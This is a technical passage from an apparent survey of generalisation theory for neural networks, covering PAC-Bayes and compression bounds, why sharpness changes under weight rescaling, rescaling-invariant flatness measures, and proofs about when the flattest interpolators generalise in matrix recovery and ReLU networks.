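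$$\mu_i=\min_{x\in S}\frac{\lVert W_i\,a_{i-1}(x)\rVert}{\lVert W_i\rVert_F\,\lVert a_{i-1}(x)\rVert},$$

where $a_{i-1}(x)$ is the input that layer $i$ receives. A random matrix from the example has a cushion of about 0.1. The greatest possible value is 1, for a matrix of rank one that is perfectly aligned with its inputs. Layers with large cushions pass on the signal better than they pass on random noise.

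Approximating a stable layer's weights also changes its output little. Arora and colleagues describe each weight matrix by its products with a set of random matrices, fixed before anyone sees the data, and need fewer products when the cushions are large. A counting bound then applies to the compressed network, whose effective number of parameters grows with $\sum_i1/(\mu_i\mu_{i\to})^2$. Here $\mu_{i\to}$ is a similar cushion for the path from layer $i$ to later layers. The theorem also assumes that the network responds almost linearly to the compression error.

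On VGG-19, the new bound was many orders of magnitude below the earlier norm-based bounds, the best of which was about $10^{15}$, ignoring depth and logarithmic factors. The new bound was still vacuous, because the sixth layer alone had about 3.5 million effective parameters and there were only 50,000 training images. That layer has only 590,000 weights. The twelfth layer had just 23,000 effective parameters for its 2.4 million weights. The guarantee covers the compressed network but not the original, because stability was established only on training inputs.

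Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience*, extended the stability to unseen inputs. They treat a condition such as "this hidden layer's output is not too long" like a classification with a margin. If the condition holds by a margin on the training data, and noise rarely disturbs it on a given input, a PAC-Bayes argument shows that it also holds on most unseen inputs. They work up from the lowest layer because each layer's stability depends on the conditions below it. They avoid the product of spectral norms because the noise only has to be harmless with high probability for each input separately. Their bound applies to the original ReLU network.

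They tested it on networks with 40 units per layer trained on MNIST. Apart from one term, the measured factors grew about 1.57 times per layer, compared with 2.15 times for the product of spectral norms. Over ten extra layers, that is growth of about 90 times instead of 2,100. The remaining term is the reciprocal of the smallest pre-activation, the value a unit receives before the ReLU. The proof requires every pre-activation on the training data to be far enough from zero that noise never switches a unit on or off. In practice some are extremely close to zero, so the reciprocal is very large. This made the bound orders of magnitude larger than the spectral ones at moderate depth, though it was smaller at 28 layers. Ignoring the half of the units closest to zero would reduce the term to around 100, but the proof only works if the condition holds for every unit.

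Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, avoid the reciprocal by assuming smooth activations. They change the loss so that it rises towards 1 whenever the norm of a hidden layer's output, or of the Jacobian between two layers, exceeds a threshold. The training loss stays the same if the thresholds are above the largest values on the training set. The new loss is at least as large as the old one on unseen inputs, so a bound on the new loss also bounds the old one. The new loss also has limited sensitivity to each layer everywhere. The resulting bound grows polynomially with depth rather than exponentially, provided that the measured norms stay moderate.

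Growing as a power of depth is an advantage only in deep networks. Suppose the weights are as in the example, the largest Jacobian norm is 2 and the longest hidden-layer output has length 1. With constants set to 1 and logarithms dropped, the simplified form of their theorem gives about 80,000 for ten layers, compared with 7,200 for the spectral bounds. For twenty layers it gives 1.5 million, compared with 21 million. The full theorem uses each Jacobian norm separately and may give a smaller value, but it would have to be far smaller to fall below 1.

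A later definition handles ReLU networks without the reciprocal and comes closest to sharpness. For Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, the all-layer margin $m(x,y)$ is the size of the smallest disturbance, spread over all the layers at once, that makes the network misclassify the example. They measure each layer's disturbance relative to the length of the layer's input. For a network with no training errors, they prove

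$$L_D(w)\lesssim\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac1{m(x_j,y_j)^2}}\;\log^2n,$$

up to a small remainder. Here $C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$ and typically grows with its norms. The complexities add up instead of multiplying.

Changing a layer's weights by $U_i$ changes its output by at most $\lVert U_i\rVert$ times the length of its input, so if $\sqrt{\sum_i\lVert U_i\rVert^2}<m(x,y)$, the prediction on $x$ cannot change. The all-layer margin therefore guarantees flatness at a finite scale, for one example at a time and measured by classification errors instead of the loss. It needs no second derivatives, but it is hard to compute. A search for the smallest disturbance that causes an error may stop at a larger one, which overstates the margin and makes the bound look tighter than it is. A few examples with very small margins can also dominate the average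 of $1/m^2$. If 49,999 examples have an all-layer margin of 0.5, adding one with a margin of 0.001 raises this average from 4 to 24.

For networks with one hidden layer, Biggs and Guedj (2022) found a way to remove the noise exactly. Take a unit that outputs only the sign of its input, $+1$ or $-1$, and add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to its incoming weights $u$. Its average output is

$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{u^\top x}{\sqrt2\,\lVert x\rVert}\right),$$

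where erf is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. A network of such erf units is therefore the exact average of noisy sign networks, so passing from the noisy networks to the deterministic one requires neither a Taylor expansion nor a product of norms. *A Generalization Bound for Nearly-Linear Networks* (2024) describes their result as the first non-vacuous bound that applies directly to the learned network. The identity does not carry over to deeper networks, because the average output of several noisy layers in sequence is generally not what one gets by averaging each layer separately.

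## Rescaling the weights changes sharpness but not the network

Curvature-based and norm-based bounds are both computed from a network's weights, but many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the network's outputs nor its test error. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used such rescaling symmetries to show that most measures of flatness then in use cannot explain generalisation by themselves.

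### One function, many curvatures

Take the two-weight network again, with $a$ and $b$ for the weights and $L=\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ for the loss. Every point on the curve $ab=1$ has zero loss and gives the same function, which returns its input unchanged. On that curve

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{tr}(H)=a^2+b^2,$$

and the eigenvalues are $a^2+b^2$ and 0. The trace is 2 at $a=b=1$, but 100.01 at $a=10$, $b=0.1$, and about 10,000 at $a=100$, $b=0.01$. Finite-scale sharpness changes too. The worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.011 from the first point and by 0.50 from the second, where such a step can wipe out $b$ altogether.

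The same thing happens in any ReLU network, because $\max(0,\alpha z)=\alpha\max(0,z)$ for positive $\alpha$. Multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ does not change the function, but it divides the Hessian's entries for the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those for the second by $\alpha^2$. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can be rescaled into an equivalent one where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds any chosen number. Allowing a few large eigenvalues does not help much, because rescaling a network with several layers can make all the non-zero eigenvalues large at once, except for at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer.

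Measuring flatness by volume has a different problem, because the volume can be infinite. In the example, the loss stays below a small tolerance in a strip along the curve $ab=1$. The strip narrows in proportion to $1/a$, too slowly for its area to be finite. The volume is also infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless a whole layer is zero, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes also depend on the scaling. Doubling a first layer of 100,000 weights and halving an output layer of 1,000 shortens their description by 99,000 bits without changing the function.

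Keskar and colleagues also measured sharpness by searching for the worst perturbation within a random subspace. This was the only measure for which Dinh and colleagues found no rescaling of ordinary ReLU networks that undermines it. They could undermine it in networks with weight normalisation, where each weight vector is expressed as a length times a direction $v/\lVert v\rVert$. The length of $v$ does not affect the output of these networks, so making $v$ ten times longer reduces the curvature with respect to $v$ a hundredfold.

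### What the argument refutes and what it leaves standing

Because two settings of the weights can compute the same function but have different traces, no formula can predict the generalisation gap from the trace alone. But in ordinary ReLU networks, rescaling cannot make a solution arbitrarily flat. If two layers contribute $T_1$ and $T_2$ to the trace, rescaling turns the sum into $T_1/\alpha^2+\alpha^2T_2$, which is at least $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$. In the example, the trace never falls below 2. The argument therefore shows that sharp solutions can generalise well, as the paper's title says, but not that flat ones can generalise badly. It also doesn't affect theorems about the flattest interpolators (settings with zero training loss), because the smallest trace among all the settings that compute a given function does not depend on which of them training reached.

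Bounds that also contain a weight-distance term remain valid, but rescaling can make them much looser. With a prior centred on zero, the squared distance $R^2$ and the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ both equal $a^2+b^2$ in the example. For $n=50{,}000$, the expression $2R\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H)/n}$ is 0.018 at $a=b=1$ and 0.89 at $a=10$, $b=0.1$. Each value is correct for noisy copies of the network with those weights. A bound for the deterministic network may use whichever scaling gives the smaller value, because rescaling doesn't change the population loss and PAC-Bayes inequalities hold for all posteriors at once.

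A fair objection is that nobody trains a network and then rescales it. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, points out that the same rescaling also changes the gradient arbitrarily, yet gradient descent works well in practice. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so a run that starts with weights of similar size never reaches $(10,0.1)$. Raw sharpness may therefore carry some information about networks trained in the same way. This defence is weaker for comparisons across architectures, optimisers or levels of weight decay, which can all change the balance between layers.

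### Larger outputs make the cross-entropy flatter

Granziol thinks another confound matters more. Once a classifier fits its data, training can lower the cross-entropy further just by enlarging the outputs. The predicted classes stay the same, but the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the middle matrix of the Gauss-Newton term, $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, approaches zero. This matrix shrinks exponentially in the outputs, while the derivatives of the outputs grow only as a power of the weights, so the curvature eventually falls.

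Suppose the two-weight network now separates two classes, with loss $\ln(1+e^{-ab})$ on an example of the first class. The trace of the Hessian is $p(1-p)(a^2+b^2)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. The trace is 0.39 at $a=b=1$, 0.14 at $a=b=2$ and 0.0022 at $a=b=3$, although the predicted class stays the same.

A weight-distance term does not fix this, because it grows far more slowly than the curvature shrinks. At $a=b=5$ the trace is about $7\times10^{-10}$, and it is practically the same if the loss is 1 minus the probability of the correct class, which stays between 0 and 1. For $n=50{,}000$, the formula for the best noise level then gives a standard deviation of 35. Noise that large on weights of 5 would reverse the prediction about half the time. The second-order calculation is no longer valid at that noise level, and only measuring the actual rise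 in loss at a finite noise scale shows this.

Granziol tested the prediction with L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and usually improves test accuracy. For logistic regression on MNIST, raising the penalty from 0 to 0.0001 and 0.0005 raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.00% and 94.08%. The Hessian's top eigenvalue also rose, from 12.26 to 14.17 and 15.84, as did its mean eigenvalue, from 0.0132 to 0.0153 and 0.0171. The penalty's own curvature is too small to explain these increases. This is the cleanest of the experiments because logistic regression has no hidden layers to rescale, and its loss is convex, so there are no separate flat and sharp minima to choose between.

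The effect was much larger in deep networks. A 164-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100 reached 77.36% validation accuracy with the penalty and 73.12% without it, and both versions fitted at least 99.89% of the training images. The Frobenius norm of the Hessian was 60 times as large for the more accurate network. In a wide residual network, the regularised solution had a top eigenvalue almost 30 times as large and was over five points more accurate. But these networks use batch normalisation, which makes the outputs independent of the scale of many weights, much as weight normalisation does. Shrinking those weights raises the curvature even if the outputs do not change, so the large ratios probably reflect both confounds.

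### Noise in proportion to the weights

Rescaling changes sharpness because the noise stays the same while the weights change. The obvious remedy is to make the noise proportional to the weights. The adaptive Hessian does this by multiplying each row and column of $H$ by the magnitude of the corresponding weight:

$$H_{\mathrm{ad}}=\mathrm{diag}(|w|)\,H\,\mathrm{diag}(|w|).$$

On the curve $ab=1$ with positive weights, all four entries of the adaptive Hessian are 1, so its trace and top eigenvalue are 2 everywhere. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes all its sharpness measures this way, with a finite-scale version that multiplies Gaussian noise by $|w|$. The adaptive Hessian removes the effect of rescaling whole layers and single units, but not the output-scale confound.

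The adaptive Hessian has no generalisation bound of its own, and the standard argument gives a poor one. If the noise variances depend on the trained weights, they must be chosen from a list of candidates, and each choice increases the bound. Suppose that the list has 40 entries, as before, and the network has ten layers with 100 inputs and 100 units each. In the linear PAC-Bayes bound with $\beta=1/2$ and $n=50{,}000$, choosing one variance per layer adds 0.0015 in total, while choosing one for each of the 100,000 weights adds 15, which is no better than counting parameters.

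Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, keep the number of choices small. They first repeat the calculation that gave $2R\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H)/n}$, but with a separate noise level for each layer and a prior centred on zero. The result is proportional to

$$\sum_l\lVert W_l\rVert_F\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(H_l)},$$

where $H_l$ is the part of the Hessian that belongs to layer $l$. In the example each layer contributes $|a||b|=1$, so the sum is 2 at every scaling. This matrix-normalised sharpness removes the rescaling of layers but still changes when only one unit's weights are larger.

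Their second measure, normalised sharpness, sets each weight's noise level to the product of a factor for its row and a factor for its column. A numerical optimiser finds the factors that minimise the sum of the curvature and norm terms. Rescaling a unit multiplies one row by $\alpha$ and divides one column of the next matrix by $\alpha$, and the best factors change to compensate, so the minimum stays the same. For the ten-layer network, this requires 2,000 choices of noise level, which add about 0.30 to the bound.

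Normalised sharpness is also unchanged under a symmetry that changes the adaptive Hessian trace. Two identical ReLU branches, each with weights $W/2$, give the same outputs as one branch with weights $W$ and another with weights zero, but the adaptive trace is twice as large in the second arrangement. To address the output-scale confound, Tsuzuku and colleagues divide each example's scores by their standard deviation across classes before computing the cross-entropy, a choice they describe as heuristic.

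The PAC-Bayes derivation explains the form of these measures but does not prove a bound, because it uses the second-order approximation and sets negative curvature to zero. It also assumes that the trained network's population loss is not much higher than that of its noisy copies, and proving this is the hard part of derandomisation.

### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the features instead of the weights. They choose one layer, with weight matrix $W$, which receives a vector of $m$ features $\phi(x)$ from the layers below. For any $m\times m$ matrix $A$,

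$$W(\phi+A\phi)=(W+WA)\phi,$$

so disturbing the features by $A\phi$ has the same effect as disturbing the weights by $WA$. A network that tolerates the weight disturbance at a training example will therefore give nearly the same loss on unseen examples with similar features, provided that they have the same label. Averaging over random rotations $A$, scaled to size $\delta$, gives a rise in loss of about $\tfrac{\delta^2}{2m}\kappa$ at a local minimum, where

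$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{s,s'}).$$

Here $w_s$ is a row of $W$, and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives with respect to rows $s$ and $s'$. Despite its name, a smaller relative flatness $\kappa$ means a flatter solution. In the two-weight example, $\kappa$ is $a^2b^2=1$ for either layer. Rescaling whole layers does not change $\kappa$, and neither does rescaling single units, except for those that produce the features. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the training set, and multiplying the matching column of $W$ by that standard deviation, removes the exception. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) similarly relates invariant sharpness to how robust the outputs are to changes in internal representations.

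Relative flatness does come with a bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to smaller terms,

$$L_D(w)-L_S(w)\lesssim n^{-2/(4+m)}\left(\frac{\kappa}{2m}+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt\delta}\right).$$

The assumptions are strong. The weights must be at a local minimum, the features must have a smooth density and determine the label, and labels must be nearly constant around each training example. $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the unknown distribution of the features and do not shrink with $\kappa$, so the bound may not be small even for a perfectly flat solution. With 10 features and $n=50{,}000$, the factor in front is 0.21. With 512 features, a common number in image classifiers, it is 0.96, and halving it would take $2^{258}$ times as much data. Petzka and colleagues attribute this to their worst-case treatment of the feature distribution and expect real data to behave better.

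The output-scale confound remains. For the last layer of a softmax classifier, one example with features $h$ contributes

$$\kappa=\lVert h\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)W\big).$$

With two classes, a single feature equal to 1 and class weights of 1 and $-1$, this quantity is 0.42. Making both weights five times larger reduces it to 0.0045. A network that fits random labels with near certainty therefore also counts as flat. Only the theorem's assumption about nearby labels excludes such a network.

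In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) adapt relative flatness to convolutional networks. They consider networks that end in a convolutional layer, global average pooling (which averages each of the layer's outputs over all positions) and a softmax. Convolution and averaging are both linear, so the score for class $j$ is the dot product of its filter $k_j$ and the average patch $\bar\phi$ of the layer's input. The last layer's Hessian trace on one example is therefore exactly $\lVert\bar\phi\rVert^2\sum_jp_j(1-p_j)$, which can be computed without the random vectors of Hutchinson's estimator. Their flatness measure multiplies each class's term by $\lVert k_j\rVert^2$.

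Leaving out the terms that pair different classes removes an invariance of the original measure. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ changes all scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. In the two-class example, adding 10 to both weights leaves $\kappa$ at 0.42 but raises the sum over same-class terms from 0.21 to 21. Taleghani and colleagues also describe their measure as invariant to rescaling single units, but the exception for units that produce the features applies here too. With two features of 1 and a filter of $(1,1)$, multiplying one feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 raises $\lVert k\rVert^2\lVert\bar\phi\rVert^2$ from 4 to 102. Taleghani and colleagues state the bound of Petzka and colleagues with their measure in place of $\kappa$. The original theorem does not directly justify this substitution, because the shortened sum can be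 smaller than $\kappa$, as it is in the two-class example before 10 is added.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found the same weakness in another shortcut, the upper limit $\lVert W\rVert_F^2\lVert h\rVert^2(1-\lVert p\rVert^2)$, which other researchers had used to certify robustness and regularise training. In the two-class example, adding 10 to both weights raises it from 0.42 to 42. Even the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the value on average, compared with weights that average zero across classes. Subtracting the mean row from $W$ before computing the limit removes the dependence on shifts and gives the smallest value that any such shift allows.

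### Information geometry

A more general approach measures the size of a weight change by how much it changes the network's predictions. For small changes, the Fisher information matrix $F$ provides this measure. It is the average of $gg^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the network's own predictions. For a softmax classifier on its training inputs, $F$ equals the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}H)$. At a minimum, $F$ and $H$ transform in the same way under a smooth, invertible reparameterisation of the weights, so the trace does not change.

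Rescaling symmetries leave $F$ without an inverse. Moving along the curve $ab=1$ changes no prediction, so $F$ has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Ignoring the zero directions makes the trace well defined but uninformative. In the example, $F$ equals $H$, so the trace is 1 at every point. More generally, wherever prediction errors contribute little to the Hessian, $H$ is close to $F$ and the trace is roughly the number of directions that affect the predictions.

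Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonals of $H$ and $F$ in their experiments, with a small constant added to each entry of $F$. They acknowledge that this gives up exact invariance under general changes of the weights. Using the diagonals still removes the effect of rescaling layers and units, apart from the effect of the constant, because both diagonals scale in the same way.

Their PAC-Bayes bound does not connect the measure to generalisation. The printed formula has the sharpness in the denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises, but the paper concludes the opposite. The denominator also contains the smallest eigenvalue of $F$, which the rescaling symmetry makes zero.

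Invariance alone is not a reason to prefer the Fisher matrix. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) argues that any way of measuring distance gives invariant flatness if it is transformed along with the weights. If $(10,0.1)$ is a new description of the point $(1,1)$, with $a$ in units a tenth as large and $b$ in units ten times as large, converting the units back gives a trace of 2. But someone given only the trained weights $(10,0.1)$ does not know that they need converting. The advantage of the Fisher matrix for rescaling symmetries is that it takes the units from the network's predictions.

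Two older measures are also invariant to rescaling. The Fisher-Rao norm, in the form that Tsuzuku and colleagues discuss, multiplies each squared weight by the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. It is zero at every interpolator of the two-weight problem because the gradients vanish there. The other measure is the information-geometric sharpness of Jang and co-workers (2022), which *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) left out because it was not feasible to compute for the networks and datasets studied.

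### The same test applied to norms

Norm-based measures face the same symmetries. Tsuzuku and colleagues give an example with one hidden layer of two units, where

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing the first row of $W_1$ by 10 and multiplying the first column of $W_2$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The table compares three norms before and after this change, and at two scalings of the two-weight network.

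| Measure | $a=b=1$ | $a=10$, $b=0.1$ | Two units, original | Two units, one rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of all weights | 1.41 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 86.7 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1 | 1 | 72 | 433 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 | 134 | 134 |

The plain weight norm changes both when whole layers are rescaled and when a single unit is. The spectral product stays the same when whole layers are rescaled, but the single-unit rescaling makes it six times as large, so the spectral bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues can also differ between networks that compute the same function. The path norm stays the same under both rescalings because every path through a hidden unit contains one weight that grows and one that shrinks by the same factor.

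Norms measured from the initial weights depend on rescaling again, even path norms, because rescaling the trained weights does not rescale the initial ones. Enlarging the outputs is less of a problem for norm-based bounds than for curvature, because these bounds divide by the margins. Cheng and colleagues use a function norm instead of a norm of the weights. It is the overall size of the network's scores on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's mean score. Changing the weights without changing the function does not affect this norm, but it has no margin to divide by, so it grows whenever the outputs do.

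## Models simple enough to prove whether flat minima generalise

Rescaling cannot lower the trace of the Hessian indefinitely, so every function that a network can compute has a smallest trace. Several groups have asked whether the flattest interpolators, those with the smallest trace of all, generalise. In small enough models they can prove the answer without the weight-distance term that PAC-Bayes bounds need. The flattest interpolators generalise in some cases and not in others, depending heavily on the architecture and the data.

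Most of the proofs start from the same identity. At an interpolator the prediction errors are zero, so only the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian remains. With half the mean squared error as the loss,

$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\nabla_w f_w(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The flattest interpolators are therefore the ones whose outputs on the training inputs respond least, on average, to small changes in the weights.

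### Recovering low-rank matrices

*Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* (Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) studies an unknown $d_1\times d_2$ matrix $M$ of rank $r$. The learner sees $m$ numbers, each a weighted sum $\langle A_i,M\rangle$ of the entries of $M$ with known weights $A_i$, and fits a product $LR^\top$ to them. The factors $L$ and $R$ may have far more than $r$ columns, so many products fit the data perfectly. Generalising means recovering $M$. The paper measures flatness by the trace of the Hessian, dividing the contributions of $L$ and $R$ by $d_1$ and $d_2$ to allow for their different sizes.

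For an interpolator, this scaled trace is proportional to $\lVert D_1L\rVert_F^2+\lVert D_2R\rVert_F^2$, where the matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ depend only on the weights $A_i$. Many pairs of factors give the same product $X$. Choosing the flattest pair for each $X$ reduces this sum to $2\lVert D_1XD_2\rVert_*$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Minimising the nuclear norm is a standard way to find low-rank matrices, because it tends to set small singular values to exactly zero.

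Suppose, for example, three entries of a $2\times2$ matrix are known to be 1 and the fourth is unknown. With half the summed squared error as the loss, the smallest possible trace of the Hessian is 6 if the fourth entry is 1, and 6.9 if it is 0. Of all possible values for the fourth entry, 1 gives the smallest trace, and the resulting matrix has rank one. Minimising the sum of squared entries would instead set the fourth entry to 0.

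If the entries of the $A_i$ are independent standard Gaussians and $m$ is at least a constant times $r(d_1+d_2)$, then with high probability every flattest solution recovers $M$ exactly. For a $100\times100$ matrix of rank 2, $r(d_1+d_2)$ is 400, compared with 10,000 unknown entries, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant. The proof uses the restricted isometry property, meaning that the measurements of any low-rank matrix are about as large, on average, as the matrix itself. This property makes $D_1$ and $D_2$ nearly proportional to the identity, and exact recovery then follows from known theorems about the nuclear norm.

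Ding and colleagues also cover a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, whose units square their input, and output weights fixed at $+1$ or $-1$. The inputs are Gaussian with dimension $d$, and another network of this kind, with $r$ units, generates the labels. With a constant times $rd$ examples, every flattest interpolator computes exactly the same function as the network that generated the labels, however many units the interpolator has.

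Their guarantee is weaker for matrix completion, where the learner sees a random subset of the entries. Ignoring constants, it requires a fraction $\frac1\gamma\sqrt{r\ln d/d}$ of the entries for a relative error of $\gamma$ in the nuclear norm. For a $100\times100$ matrix of rank 2 and an error of one half, that is about 61% of the entries. Their simulations suggest that flat solutions recover the matrix exactly from fewer entries.

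### Deeper linear networks

Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, replace the two factors with a product of $L$ weight matrices, which is a linear network of depth $L$. With $d_0$ inputs and $d_L$ outputs, and under the restricted isometry property with error $\delta$, the smallest trace for a given product $X$ is within a factor $1\pm\delta$ of

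$$L\,(d_0d_L)^{1/L}\,\lVert X\rVert_*^{\,2-2/L}.$$

In the two-weight network, $L=2$ and the other quantities are all 1, so the formula gives 2, the smallest trace on the curve $ab=1$. At every depth the trace increases with the nuclear norm, so the flattest interpolator has nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm. With $\delta=0.1$, its nuclear norm exceeds the minimum by at most 22%. The hidden layers' widths do not matter, provided they are large enough for the network to represent every matrix.

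Recovering the right matrix from a small nuclear norm requires more than it does at depth two. Gatmiry and colleagues bound the squared error by $8\delta\lVert M\rVert_*^2/(1-\delta)^2$. Guessing zero for every entry has squared error $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$, so even for a rank-one matrix, where the two norms agree, the bound is smaller than this only if $\delta$ is below about 0.10. The required number of Gaussian measurements is still proportional to $d_0+d_L$, up to logarithms, whereas the interpolator with the smallest Frobenius norm needs a number proportional to $d_0d_L$. With 2,000 measurements of a $100\times100$ matrix, that interpolator's expected error is 80% of the error from guessing zero.

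Flatness does better in this comparison because the target has low rank. For a $100\times100$ matrix with 100 equal singular values, $\lVert M\rVert_*^2$ is 100 times $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$. The bound then requires at least 20,000 measurements, twice the number of entries in the matrix, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The preference for low rank also depends on which weights can vary. Ding and colleagues found that if every weight matrix must be diagonal, the flattest solution minimises a rescaled sum of the singular values raised to the power $2-2/L$. At depth two this is again the nuclear norm, but at large depth it approaches the squared Frobenius norm, and minimising that does not favour low rank. Even when a full network has the same non-zero weights as a diagonal one, its zero off-diagonal weights still contribute to the trace.

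### Minima that survive a large step

A large step size prevents ordinary gradient descent from settling at sharp minima, even though the algorithm does not explicitly minimise sharpness. Near a minimum, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $h$ by $1-\eta h$. If $h>2/\eta$, the displacement grows at every step. Gradient descent can therefore stay only at a minimum where the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is at most $2/\eta$, which is 20 for a step size of 0.1.

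For a two-layer ReLU network with a single input, this limit restricts the function itself. The output $\sum_ja_j\max(0,w_jx+b_j)$ is a chain of straight lines, and its slope changes by $|a_jw_j|$ where unit $j$ switches on. Let $q_j$ be the share of training inputs on which the unit is active, and $\mu_j$ the average distance of the inputs beyond its switching point, counting inactive inputs as zero. At an interpolator, $\lambda_{\max}$ is at least the squared length of the average output gradient. Keeping only the derivatives with respect to $a_j$ and $b_j$, and using $s^2+t^2\ge2st$, gives

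$$\sum_j|a_jw_j|\,q_j\mu_j\le\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\le\frac1\eta.$$

So a large step size limits the function's total bending, with each unit's bend weighted by $q_j\mu_j$. If the inputs are spread evenly over $[-1,1]$, a unit that switches on at 0 has weight $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=0.125$, and one that switches on at 0.9 has weight 0.000125. The function can bend sharply near the edge of the data, but in the middle it cannot zigzag enough to pass through every noisy point.

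Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) review the guarantees that follow from this kind of argument in *Flatness and Generalization*. Qiao and co-workers (2024) proved one for ReLU regression with one input. Liang and co-workers (2025) allowed more inputs, but their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows. Vardhan and colleagues report that when the number of examples is about equal to the number of inputs $d$, the bound on the excess error is of order $d^{-1/d}$. This expression equals 0.79 for ten inputs and 0.95 for a hundred.

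The weights $q_j\mu_j$ suggest why. On a line, a unit can separate one training input from all the others only if that input is at an end of the data. In many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any single training input from the rest, so $q_j\mu_j$ can be very small for every unit. A network made of such units can fit each example separately while its loss surface stays flat.

### Memorising networks with minimal trace

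Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, built such a network and proved that no interpolator is flatter. Each input is a vector of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the label is the product of the first two entries. This is the XOR problem with $d-2$ irrelevant entries. The model is a two-layer ReLU network with biases in the first layer.

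For two corners $x_i$ and $x$ of the cube $\{-1,1\}^d$, the product $x_i^\top x$ is $d$ if they are the same and at most $d-2$ otherwise. A unit that computes $\max(0,x_i^\top x-(d-1))$ is therefore active only at the corner $x_i$. With one such unit per training example and suitable output weights, the network fits all $n$ labels and outputs 0 at every other corner. If an output of 0 counts as a mistake, the network's error rate over all corners is $1-n/2^d$, which is about 0.9999999 for $n=100$ and $d=30$.

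To show that this network is among the flattest, Wen and colleagues bound the gradient at each example from below. Write $A_i$ for the set of units active on $x_i$, $z_{ij}$ for their activations and $a_j$ for their output weights. Counting the bias as a weight on a constant input of 1,

$$\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert^2=(\lVert x_i\rVert^2+1)\sum_{j\in A_i}a_j^2+\sum_{j\in A_i}z_{ij}^2\;\ge\;2\sqrt{\lVert x_i\rVert^2+1}\;|y_i|.$$

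The inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz and the requirement that the products $a_jz_{ij}$ sum to the label $y_i$. It holds for every interpolator, and the memorising network achieves equality when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are in the right proportion. With 30 inputs, the trace is then $2\sqrt{31}\approx11.1$.

A network with four units, each responding to one combination of signs of the first two inputs, also achieves equality. It solves the task perfectly and has the same trace of 11.1, so a measure based on the trace alone cannot distinguish the two networks. Rescaling does not explain the tie, because both networks are already at their flattest scaling.

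Without a bias, a unit that is active on $x$ is inactive on $-x$, so it responds to about half of the cube and cannot single out one corner. Wen and colleagues prove that, among networks without biases, all the flattest interpolators do generalise, with a mean squared error of order $d/n$ up to logarithms, once $n$ exceeds a constant times $d\ln d$. They show that a minimal trace limits the path norm and then apply a norm-based bound, so flatness helps in this model because it implies a small norm.

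They also trained networks on 100 examples with 30 inputs each, using SAM with a batch size of 1. Earlier theory had shown that, with small steps, this variant favours interpolators with a small trace.

| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest interpolators generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for special training sets | Yes |
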